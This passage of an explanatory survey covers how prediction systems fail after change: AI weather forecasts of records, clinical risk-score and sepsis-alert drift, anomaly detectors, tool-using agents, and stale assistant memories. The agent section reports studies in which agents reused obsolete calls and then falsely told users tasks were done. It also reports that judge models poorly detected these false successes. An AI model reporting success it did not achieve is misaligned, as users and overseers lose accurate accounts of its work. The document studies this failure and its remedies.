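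They also separated how much information a forecast contains from how far its numbers are off. By this measure, the models' forecasts contained broadly similar information about records, and most of the difference between their scores came from calibration. A cautious forecast can therefore still be useful to someone who knows it is cautious. If forecasts of 38 °C have often come before temperatures of 41 °C, a meteorologist who sees 38 °C can warn of a possible record.

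Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, made this correction statistically. They converted each forecast into a range of outcomes, based on what had happened after higher and lower forecasts from the same model. After this correction, GraphCast scored better than HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time they tested against ERA5. The result shows potential rather than actual performance, because they fitted the correction to the same year they used for the test.

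### Ensembles and the probability of a record

An ensemble, which is a set of many forecasts for the same day, can show a small chance of extreme heat that a forecast of the mean can't. The share of those forecasts that exceed the old record is an estimate of the probability of breaking it. Newer AI systems also produce ensembles, so researchers can compare them directly with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble.

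Wessel and colleagues tested two operational AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on record heat in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than that of the physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, depending on the lead time. For the AI ensembles, this share was 9% to 21%.

Twelve hours before the London heat of 19 July 2022, for example, every member of the physics-based ensemble was still too cool, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. A physics-based model can therefore also give intervals that are too narrow and too low. A simple statistical correction to this ensemble greatly reduced the share of records above every member, to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble still had worse probability scores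 for records than the AI ensembles.

The AI ensembles also did better when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. Their Brier scores for records were 7% to 19% better, and they missed 50% to 52% of station records entirely, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. The results against ERA5 were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times.

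Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, also in 2022. Their score measures only the range beyond the old record, but it includes days when no record was set, so it penalises false alarms. For two-day forecasts checked against ERA5, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and 34% to 41% better on cold. On wind, three were 16% to 19% better and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

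These gains don't necessarily mean better forecasts of the records themselves. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat came from cases in which no record occurred. On heat records that did occur, its whole forecast distribution scored 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Giving a low probability to records that don't happen is a skill, but the original study questioned how well models forecast the records that do happen.

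The advantage on heat grew to between 55% and 62% for temperatures at least two standard deviations beyond the old record, whereas a cap would be expected to shrink it. But only 28 cases were that extreme, and the physics-based ensemble forecast such temperatures about eight times as often as they occurred. Much of the growing advantage may therefore come from the ensemble's false alarms.

### What the weather dispute leaves standing

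The original finding holds in a narrower form. Single-value AI forecasts are often not extreme enough when a record is broken, and anyone who treats them as the likely maximum will underestimate some heatwaves and storms. The bias grows with the margin by which the record is broken, but this is much weaker evidence for a cap, because a perfect forecast of the mean would show the same pattern.

The ensembles show that AI models can forecast beyond past records, at least for temperature. But the evidence comes from a single year, depends partly on the reference, and is less consistent for wind. Wessel and colleagues say they don't rule out limits on how far AI models can extrapolate.

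Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models do. Only a handful of the papers dealt with record-breaking weather, and almost all the evidence concerned single-value AI forecasts. They excluded preprints from the formal review but mention contrasting results in some of them.

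Two studies in the review address extrapolation more directly. In one, Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from the training data of an AI model, FourCastNet, which then struggled to predict storms of the highest category. Because the researchers controlled what the model had seen, this result is better evidence of a real limit than a bias on selected records is.

The other study looked at the extreme rain in Dubai in 2024, which was roughly twice the highest amount in the training data for that region. Two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead, probably because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A global model's training data may therefore include close precedents for a local record, and the hardest test is weather that has none.

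### Zillow's home-buying losses

In November 2021, the American property company Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its business of buying and reselling homes. The company reported a write-down of about $304 million for the third quarter because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to get for them. Its offers depended on forecasts of house prices several months ahead.

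An outdated model could explain part of this loss. House prices had risen unusually fast earlier in the year, then slowed, and a model that projected the earlier growth forward would have valued homes too highly. But Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the forecasts had been wrong in both directions at different times, and by more than the company had modelled as possible. The shop's model errs in only one direction while sales stay at 130. Errors in both directions fit better with a model that was slow to follow a volatile market and gave error ranges that were too narrow.

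Selection may also have contributed, because owners could reject low offers. Suppose a company's valuations are right on average, but half are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company overpays for three quarters of the homes it buys. Across all its purchases, it overpays by an average of $10,000 per home, even though the market hasn't changed.

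The size of the write-down therefore doesn't show how much an outdated model cost Zillow. To find out, an analyst would need the company's forecasts for all the homes it valued, including those whose owners refused its offer, and the prices those homes later sold for.

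## Risk scores and alarms that mislead after a change

A risk score estimates the probability of an event, such as a patient developing sepsis, and many systems raise an alert when the score reaches a fixed threshold. After a change, the score may stay low for cases that have become dangerous. It may also rise for so many cases that staff can't follow up all the alerts.

### How a score becomes too reassuring

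A risk score can mislead when a new kind of case resembles old low-risk ones. Suppose a bank trained its fraud model mainly on stolen-card cases, so the model gives high scores to payments from unfamiliar places and devices. Then criminals start persuading customers to make the payments themselves. These payments come from the customer's own phone at home, so they get low scores.

Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from web searches. It relied too heavily on simple seasonal patterns, so it completely missed the H1N1 pandemic, which didn't follow the usual season (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, 2021).

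One remedy is a model that declines to score unfamiliar cases. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that labels such patients "indeterminate". This approach probably wouldn't catch the new fraud, because a payment from the customer's own phone looks familiar.

A predictor can also lose its meaning. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its predictions suddenly got worse when the hospital switched to data software that recorded the same measurements slightly differently. They also cite a study of insurance claims, which found that when the United States switched to a new system of diagnosis codes, the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%. If a model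 adds risk for a code that doctors have stopped using, patients who would once have had that code now get lower scores.

An outdated model can also overestimate risk. Older troponin tests, which detect heart damage, were positive almost only in heart attacks, while newer ones are positive in a variety of conditions. A model that still gives a positive result its old weight will score many patients' risk too high.

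Scores can be too low even when every predictor works as before. Logistic regression, a common type of risk model, adds the weighted inputs to a constant called the intercept, then converts the total (the log-odds of the event) into a probability. The intercept sets the overall level of the scores, so if the event becomes more common for all kinds of patients and the intercept stays the same, every score is too low.

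### When the true rate doubles

Suppose a hospital scores 10,000 patients for the risk of a serious infection and raises an alert for any score of 10% or more. The scores average 5%, and 5% of patients become infected. Then a new strain multiplies every patient's odds of infection by about 2.33, which raises the overall rate to 10%. The patients' recorded details look the same as before, so the scores still average 5%.

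| Score | Patients | Alert | Infections before | Infections after | True risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,000 | No | 140 | 318 | 4.5% |
| 8% | 2,500 | No | 200 | 421 | 16.8% |
| 32% | 500 | Yes | 160 | 261 | 52.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 alerts | 500 | 1,000 | 10% |

The number of infections without an alert rises from 340 to 739. More than half of these are in the middle group, whose true risk is now well above the threshold.

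The share of flagged patients who become infected has risen from 32% to 52%. A hospital that follows up only its alerts would see an improvement even though missed infections have more than doubled.

To correct the intercept, an analyst adds ln 2.33, or about 0.85, to every patient's log-odds. The middle group then scores 16.8%, and missed infections fall to 318. But the hospital now gets 3,000 alerts instead of 500.

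Before making this correction, the analyst should check whether infections really have become more common. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of US hospitals after the government introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while reported mortality among patients with sepsis fell. This suggests that hospitals had started using the diagnosis for milder cases.

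In real data, misses and false alarms can increase together. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010, with an alarm threshold of 10%. Among patients admitted in 2017–2019, about 11 in 100 had sepsis. For every 100 of these patients, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in 2008–2010.

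Risk scores that are too low can also reduce costs, which a manager who sees the costs first might mistake for better efficiency. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) simulated an intensive-care unit that sets its staffing by predicted risk. Multiplying every prediction by 0.7 cut the average cost from 23.4 to 17.3 in the simulation's units but raised the average staff shortage from 16.6 to 30.3. Multiplying by 1.3 raised the cost to 28.9 and reduced the shortage only to 14.5.

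### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model to identify patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. They used the same threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

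| Weeks since first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. This would raise the share of patients with an alert, but it can't explain why the number of alerts rose by 43%. If the only change had been the loss of patients without alerts, the share in the third week would have been 14% rather than 21%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, from the way the model scored COVID-19, or from both.

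The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after its nurses reported that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and write that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of the letter's writers chaired the hospital committee that decided to pause the alerts.

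Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so the alert counts don't show whether the extra alerts were false. They note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so some of the alerts may have identified patients who were in danger. But even a correct alert might have led to the wrong treatment, since many hospitals' procedures assume bacterial sepsis.

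Michigan must have switched the model back on later, because *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan and three other health systems used the original version for alerts until they installed a new one. In data from 2023 to 2025, with a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the original model had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the new version. Since most flagged patients did not have sepsis even with the new version, frequent false alarms are weak evidence of an outdated assumption. A rise in the alert rate from 9% to 23% within weeks is much better evidence that something has changed.

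With the new version, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, even though each site had tuned the model to its own patients. A threshold copied from another hospital can therefore produce far too many or too few alerts from the first day.

### Why the AUC can stay steady

Developers often judge risk scores by their AUC (also called AUROC), which measures how often a patient who has the event scores higher than one who doesn't. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would make all the probabilities wrong without changing the AUC.

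In the infection example, the AUC is 0.75 before the new strain arrives and 0.74 afterwards (tied scores count as half). Correcting the intercept cuts missed infections by more than half but leaves the AUC at 0.74.

When the event is rare, the AUC can also barely change even though false alarms increase sharply. Suppose 100 of 10,000 surgical patients die, and a model flags 60 of them along with 300 survivors. If it later flags the same 60 and 500 survivors, the share of survivors it flags rises only from 3% to 5%, which has little effect on the AUC. But the share of flagged patients who die falls from 17% to 11%. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* found a similar pattern at one hospital during the first wave. For some models that predicted death after surgery, the AUC hardly changed, but the trade-off between catching deaths and avoiding false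 alarms became much worse.

### Calibration drift in working clinical models

Calibration drift is a gradual or sudden loss of calibration after a model goes into use. One of the largest studies of it, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate a patient's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The researchers calculated the score for over 5 million patients a year from 2016 to 2020 and compared it with the patients' outcomes in the following months.

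The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the actual rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The AUC remained stable. Among patients in the top tenth of scores, the share who had an event fell from 18.3% in the first year to 14.3% in the last. A slight rise in the false alarm rate meant about 18,300 more false alarms.

The agency ranks patients by risk, and the study treated the top tenth as high-risk each year. In both 2016 and 2020, that group included 48% of the patients who had an event. Its hit rate therefore fell almost entirely because events became rarer, not because the ranking got worse. Lowering every probability to match the new event rate would improve calibration without changing who is in the top tenth.

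The change may also have been partly temporary. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, and they suggest that quarantine measures may be one reason hospitalisations later fell. A quality measure based on the score, the share of high-risk patients who receive palliative care, did not reveal the drift. It went from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, while the share of these palliative-care patients who were false alarms rose from 61% to 69%.

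*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. One measure was the calibration slope, which compares differences in predicted risk with differences in actual risk on the log-odds scale and is 1 for a well-calibrated model. At a slope of 0.71, a patient whose predicted odds are ten times another's has actual odds only about five times as high.

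| Model | AUC at validation | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope at validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

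For the deterioration and sepsis models, calibration got clearly worse in the first six months, while the AUC barely changed. The scan model's AUC, however, had already fallen by 0.03 while its calibration slope was still within the margin of error of 1. A hospital that monitored only calibration could have been slow to notice the drop.

The slope tended to be lower when more inputs were missing or late, and it had little connection with changes in patients' demographics. In the deterioration and sepsis models, the missing inputs included recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. Kopanitsa presents these findings as associations, not proof of cause, and four anonymised models are a small sample.

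Other studies of frozen models found similar drift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury, all of which kept their ability to rank patients but became less well calibrated. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a 2016 model for severe tooth loss to survey data up to 2024. Its AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.850, and the ratio of actual to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The model was for research, not in clinical use.

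How to repair a model depends on what has drifted. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes level drift, which a new intercept can correct, from structural drift, in which the weights are wrong too. In Polish intensive-care data from 2010 to 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patients' characteristics and death differed significantly between periods. These changes partly cancelled out, so the model's slope stayed near 1 and the error was mainly in its intercept. A new intercept wouldn't be enough for Kopanitsa's deterioration and sepsis models, whose slopes fell to about 0.7.

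### A correct average with one group wrong

Errors in two groups of patients can cancel out, just as opposite errors within a bin can. If a score predicts an average risk of 5% for both 9,000 men and 1,000 women, and 400 men and 100 women have an event, the predicted total of 500 is correct, but the women's actual risk is 10%.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for differences between groups using records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals, about 91% of them on men. They trained models on data from 2013 and tested them on data up to 2023, once without changes and once with updates whenever overall calibration got worse. The unchanged model for predicting pneumonia after surgery lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. The updates improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had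 opened.

The unchanged pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, so the calibration gap between them narrowed, but the accuracy gap grew. Updating improved calibration more for men, who made up most of the data. These models were built for an exploratory study, so the results show that such changes can happen but don't measure how often they happen in hospitals.

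### Fixed and adaptive anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector raises an alarm when a measurement is far from normal, and its definition of normal can become outdated. Suppose a pump bearing runs within a degree of 60 °C, and an alarm goes off above 66 °C. Then the factory switches to a thicker lubricant, and the bearing now runs safely at 70 °C. A detector with a fixed limit will raise an alarm at every reading until somebody changes the limit. If the bearing later wears out and reaches 75 °C, operators will see the same alarm they saw at 70 °C.

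The sepsis alerts are a similar documented example, although they came from a risk score. With a fixed threshold, the share of patients with an alert rose to 23% and was still at that level in the last week counted.

An adaptive detector updates its idea of normal. For example, it might compare each hourly reading with a baseline, raise an alarm if the reading is more than 6 °C higher, and then move the baseline 5% of the way towards the reading:

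new baseline = old baseline + 0.05 × (reading − old baseline)

After the temperature jumps by 10 °C, the gap shrinks to 10 × 0.95^n after n hours. After ten hours it is below 6 and the alarm stops, which is correct if the cause is a new lubricant. But the alarm also stops if a damaged bearing causes the same readings, because the detector has learned the fault as normal.

A slow fault may never set off the alarm. If the bearing warms by 0.1 °C an hour, the baseline lags by about 2 °C (0.1 / 0.05), so the gap stays well below the 6 °C needed to trigger the alarm. After ten days the bearing is at 84 °C and the alarm still hasn't gone off. The fixed limit would have caught the fault on the third day.

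Slower adaptation helps detect this fault but makes harmless changes more of a nuisance. If the baseline moves by 1% of the gap each hour, the slow fault causes an alarm after about four days, but the new lubricant causes alarms for about two days.

The top-tenth rule for the veterans' score is also a kind of adaptive threshold. If every patient's risk doubled, the rule would still flag the same number of people, so operators could not detect the change from the count of high-risk patients.

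A factory can use both kinds of detector, an adaptive one for sudden changes and a fixed limit based on the temperature the bearing can withstand. But if the new lubricant and a worn bearing both produce 70 °C, the operator can't tell them apart without other information, such as the maintenance log or a vibration measurement.

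## Software agents that repeat an obsolete procedure

A software agent takes actions itself instead of leaving them to a person. In a language-model agent, the model receives a request and a list of tools, such as a function that creates a calendar event. The model writes a call to one of the tools, a program runs the call and returns the result, and the model makes another call or replies to the user. Many agents also have a memory, which can be the conversation so far, notes from earlier sessions or scripts that worked before. With this memory, the agent doesn't have to look up a familiar tool every time, but a remembered procedure becomes outdated when the tool changes.

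### One renamed field, call by call

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A user first asks for a meeting with two people. The agent puts them in the calendar tool's `attendees` field, and the service stores the event correctly.

The service then renames the field to `guests`. The user next asks for a 60-minute "Security Review" with Grace and Erin. The agent receives this request along with an updated tool definition that lists four fields: `title`, `start_time`, `duration_minutes` and `guests`.

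The agent calls `calendar_create_event` and puts Grace and Erin in `attendees`. The service ignores the unknown field, stores an event without participants and returns `{"accepted": true}`, as it does for a correct call. The agent then tells the user that it has scheduled the event. A call to `calendar_get_event` would have shown that the event had no participants, but the agent doesn't make one. When the same model isn't given the first task, it puts the names in `guests` and the event includes both people.

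### Why real services accept outdated calls

If the service had rejected the unknown field, the agent would have received an error and could have corrected its call. Many real services don't reject such calls, partly because ignoring unknown fields lets programs written for different versions keep running.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied how commercial services respond to malformed calls. According to Xu and colleagues' summary of the results, 44 of 61 rules that appeared only in written documentation could be broken without causing an error. None of the 111 rules in a machine-checkable form, such as a list of allowed values, failed silently. Of the five services tested with a parameter that wasn't in their definition, four ignored it.

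*SilentProbe* calls one such failure a silent drop, in which a service discards a filter and returns a longer list that still looks plausible. Suppose an agent asks for overdue invoices with the filter `status`, which the service has since renamed `state`. The agent gets every invoice and may send reminders to customers who have already paid. Another failure is the semantic downgrade, in which the agent weakens its request to fit the documented options, and the service correctly answers a different question from the one the user asked.

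The figures show how services treat wrong calls but don't measure how often services change. Differences between interfaces are easy to find. Xu and colleagues point out that the highest priority is 1 in some parts of the documentation and tools for Todoist, a task manager, and 4 in others. Day 0 of the week is Monday in one standard Python function and Sunday in its JavaScript counterpart. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a service can also replace its tool definitions during a session, while an agent's notes from earlier sessions don't change.

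An agent can also follow an outdated procedure for a tool it has never used, because its model learned the procedure from old code. A deprecated programming interface is one that its developers advise against using, usually because they plan to remove it. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which language models used deprecated interfaces when completing code, had difficulty writing code for a specified version of a library, and were hard to update after a function changed. Code that calls a removed function produces an error when run, but code that calls a function that now works differently may run and give a wrong result.

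Explicit errors matter because agents can respond to them. Xu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents' recovery was 37% lower after silent failures than after explicit errors.

### Experience compared with no experience

To measure the effect of outdated experience, Xu and colleagues built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Some of these silent changes affected a name or format, such as `guests` instead of `attendees`, or a duration instead of an end time. Others kept a number's range but changed its meaning, so that priority 4 became the highest instead of the lowest.

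Each final task had three conditions. In one, the agent had no earlier task. In another, it had already completed a similar task on the same version, so its experience was valid. In the third, it had completed that task on the other version, so its experience was outdated. The agents did the earlier tasks themselves, and the researchers kept only successful attempts. They tested every change in both directions, so each version was sometimes the old one.

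The study covered six models and 12,624 episodes. The researchers excluded 136 of these episodes, mostly because the agent never completed the earlier task. A program checked what the service had stored at the end.

| Where the agent could learn of the change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by checking the result (number with a new meaning) | 63% | 100% | 23% |
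| Documentation (new field or value) | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Documentation and tool definition (new field or value) | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Documentation (number with a new meaning) | 88% | 100% | 42% |

The first row is for incomplete documentation, which gave the range of a number but not its meaning, so agents without experience had to guess. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents with outdated experience did worse than those that guessed because they all used the old meaning in their first call. The 23% that succeeded corrected themselves afterwards.

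In these runs, the old call was a reasonable first attempt, because the user had explained the numbering in the earlier task and nothing in the documentation contradicted it. The failures in the third row are harder to excuse. Half of those runs failed even though the agent had just received a tool definition containing the new field name.

Nearly all failed runs with outdated experience ended with a report that the task was done. This happened in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation. In the incomplete-documentation group, the agent told the user only 12 times that the change hadn't taken effect. The counts rely on keyword matching, so a few reports may be misclassified.

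One harmless change was to the mail client's default, which switched between replying to the sender and replying to everyone. Agents with outdated experience always specified the recipients, so the default never applied.

### No lookup, the old call and no read-back

In most failures with complete documentation, the agent didn't look up the current documentation, sent the old call, and then relied on the acknowledgement instead of checking what the service had stored.

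Experience makes the most difference at the first step. When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it every time, while agents with valid or outdated experience searched it in at most 6% of runs. Agents referred to the earlier task in their written reasoning about equally often whether their experience was valid or outdated, so operators could not use these references to tell which experience was outdated. One run of GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that a field was missing from the new definition and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

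Xu and colleagues traced 350 runs in which the agent had outdated experience but also complete documentation and typed tool definitions, which list the allowed fields and values. In 281 of these runs, the agent made the obsolete call first. It succeeded in 94 of the 97 runs where it then did a read-back, and in 1 of the 184 where it didn't.

This comparison is partly between models. Qwen3.8-Flash read back its results after every call and succeeded in every run, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Inkling never did and succeeded in 5% to 38% of runs. Qwen3.8-Flash might have done better for other reasons. But when the researchers told all six models to read back their results, the success rate rose for every model that had room to improve, which is better evidence that the check itself helps.

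### Notes, scripts and longer experience

The earlier task can cause the error even when it isn't in the conversation. In another experiment, the final request referred to something from the earlier task, such as "my review panel", so the agent needed its memory of that task to succeed. Agents without that memory succeeded at most 10% of the time.

| Form of memory | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
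|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Notes the agent wrote, all shown | 99% | 72% |
| The three most relevant notes | 96% | 76% |
| A script the agent wrote, with notes | 91% | 61% |

The agents nearly always remembered the right people or details but put them in the wrong field. Notes did less damage than the conversation, possibly because agents with notes searched the documentation more often (in 24–34% of runs, compared with 2%), but Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

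Agents with outdated experience did worse when the conversation contained more earlier tasks. They succeeded 46% of the time with one earlier task, 33% with three, and 26% with ten. Wan and colleagues' finding that models imitate their own previous replies would predict this decline, although here each of those replies had been correct.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

The researchers tried several additions to the final task, all for agents whose conversation contained outdated experience. A run with valid experience took about three calls to the model, and each call costs time and money.

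| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | not tested | |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 | not tested | |
| The same instruction, next to the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 | not tested | |
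| The documentation itself, next to the request | 99% | 2.9 | not tested | |
| Service returns the stored object after each change | 79% | 4.6 | not tested | |
| Instruction to read back and correct | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

The update notice gave the update's date and told the agent to see the documentation, but it hardly changed the result. Advice about documentation worked poorly in the system prompt, the block of standing instructions before the conversation. Agents followed it in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final tasks. By the final tasks, they had already read the old documentation once and may have seen no reason to read it again, which could explain why their success rate was lower than with no added text.

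Putting the documentation next to the request worked almost perfectly and used no more calls than a run with valid experience. But it works only if the documentation contains the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, the instruction made every agent search, and success rose by only two percentage points.

Read-back also works when nobody has documented the change, because the agent can see that a task it meant to be urgent now has the lowest priority. It takes more than twice as many calls with complete documentation and more than three times as many with incomplete documentation. These counts include correcting the mistake, so routine read-back on an unchanged service would probably take fewer calls, though the study didn't measure that. With incomplete documentation, every agent that received the instruction did a read-back, but 31% still ended with the wrong result, so seeing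 an error doesn't guarantee that the agent can fix it.

Operators of a service can also have it return the stored object after every change, so the agent sees the result without a separate request. With valid experience, this added no calls and success stayed at 100%. With outdated experience, success rose from 45%, measured in a repeat of the basic test, to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the response showed the wrong result, but the agent didn't try again.

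Xu and colleagues also suggest that developers write the meaning of a number into the tool definition and that services reject unknown fields. The researchers didn't test rejecting unknown fields, but it would produce an error where a change would otherwise go unnoticed.

### How far the results apply

The services were small and synthetic, each pair of versions differed in one detail, and the tasks were short. The models ran in a minimal loop, without the planning or checking steps that some commercial agents have. None of the six models was among the most capable of the time. Qwen3.8-Flash avoided nearly all the failures by checking its work, so the failure rates for this group don't predict those of any particular product.

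Other research suggests that the problem isn't limited to these services. Xu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents succeeded less often after 123 real MCP servers were modified. They also cite a study in which agents that stored their workflows in memory lost 11 to 14 percentage points when a website's interface changed but the tasks didn't.

Some earlier tests may have missed the effect because researchers wrote the agent's history themselves. When Xu and colleagues gave agents a hand-written earlier task that ended with a read-back, 84% also did a read-back in the final task, and 88% succeeded despite the change. When the agents had done the earlier tasks themselves, 30% did a read-back and 46% succeeded. An operator who tests an agent with a hand-written history may therefore see a much better result than the agent would achieve after its own earlier work.

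### How often agents wrongly report success

Agents also make false reports when nothing has changed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and 1,879 from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. A false success is a run in which the agent claims to have finished the task but the state of the system shows that it has not.

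On tau2-bench, agents falsely reported success in 45% to 48% of their failures when only they could act on the system. The share was 3% in a telecoms task where the simulated customer could also act. On AppWorld, it was 75.8% among coding agents that stated explicitly whether they had succeeded. As with overconfidence, only a rise in false reports of success would suggest that something is outdated.

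Operators might ask a second language model to read the transcript and catch these cases. Advani tested five judge models with five styles of prompt. None had an AUROC above 0.65 on tau2-bench, and on AppWorld's records of calls they reached only 0.54, close to chance. On tau2-bench, confident closing language influenced the judges' verdicts, even though failed runs can contain a lot of it.

A much simpler program, which scores transcripts by how often particular words appear, reached 0.83 and 0.95 on tasks that weren't in its training data. For the same number of flagged runs, it found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. It needs labelled examples from the same kind of work, and Advani recommends using it to choose which runs to inspect rather than to give a verdict on them. Such a detector could become outdated if a new model's reports use different wording.

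### Memories that later news invalidates

An assistant's memory of its user can also become outdated, often without the user saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't contradict the first, but it means that a plan for cycling to work this week would be useless.

The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, which a language model drafted and experts reviewed. In some, both messages concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, such as the broken leg, a change in one thing affects another. The researchers placed both messages among unrelated conversations of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

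They then asked three kinds of question. The first was a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second relied on a false premise, requesting a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third was an ordinary request for a commuting plan that mentioned neither the bike nor the leg. The table averages the results for both kinds of scenario.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request |
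|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 59% | 4% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% |
| LightMem, with GPT-4o mini | 37% | 1% | 16% |
| CUPMEM, with GPT-4o mini | 90% | 77% | 38% |

Questions with a false premise were by far the hardest for systems without a special remedy. Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually identify an outdated memory when asked directly, but it accepted the same memory when a question assumed it was still true.

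LightMem is a memory system that stores past messages and retrieves the relevant ones. For direct questions and questions with a false premise, it retrieved the newer message 77.5% of the time. Even when it did, it failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of those with a false premise. When a new message arrived, the three most similar stored entries included the old version in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem flagged only 3.3% of these old entries for an update. The rest stayed in memory alongside the new versions.

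Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM to settle the conflict earlier. Whenever a message arrives, CUPMEM searches for memories it might affect, then keeps, replaces or retires them, or marks the current state as unknown. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68%. Even with CUPMEM, GPT-4o mini did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests. CUPMEM's designers also wrote the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

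Some of the scenarios are ambiguous. One user is used to life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. In the benchmark, this counts as a sign that the user has moved, but the user could also be on holiday. The broken leg is temporary, so an assistant that deleted the cycling memory would be wrong again once the leg had healed. Asking the user would often be better than keeping or deleting the memory.

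### Rules that change without notice

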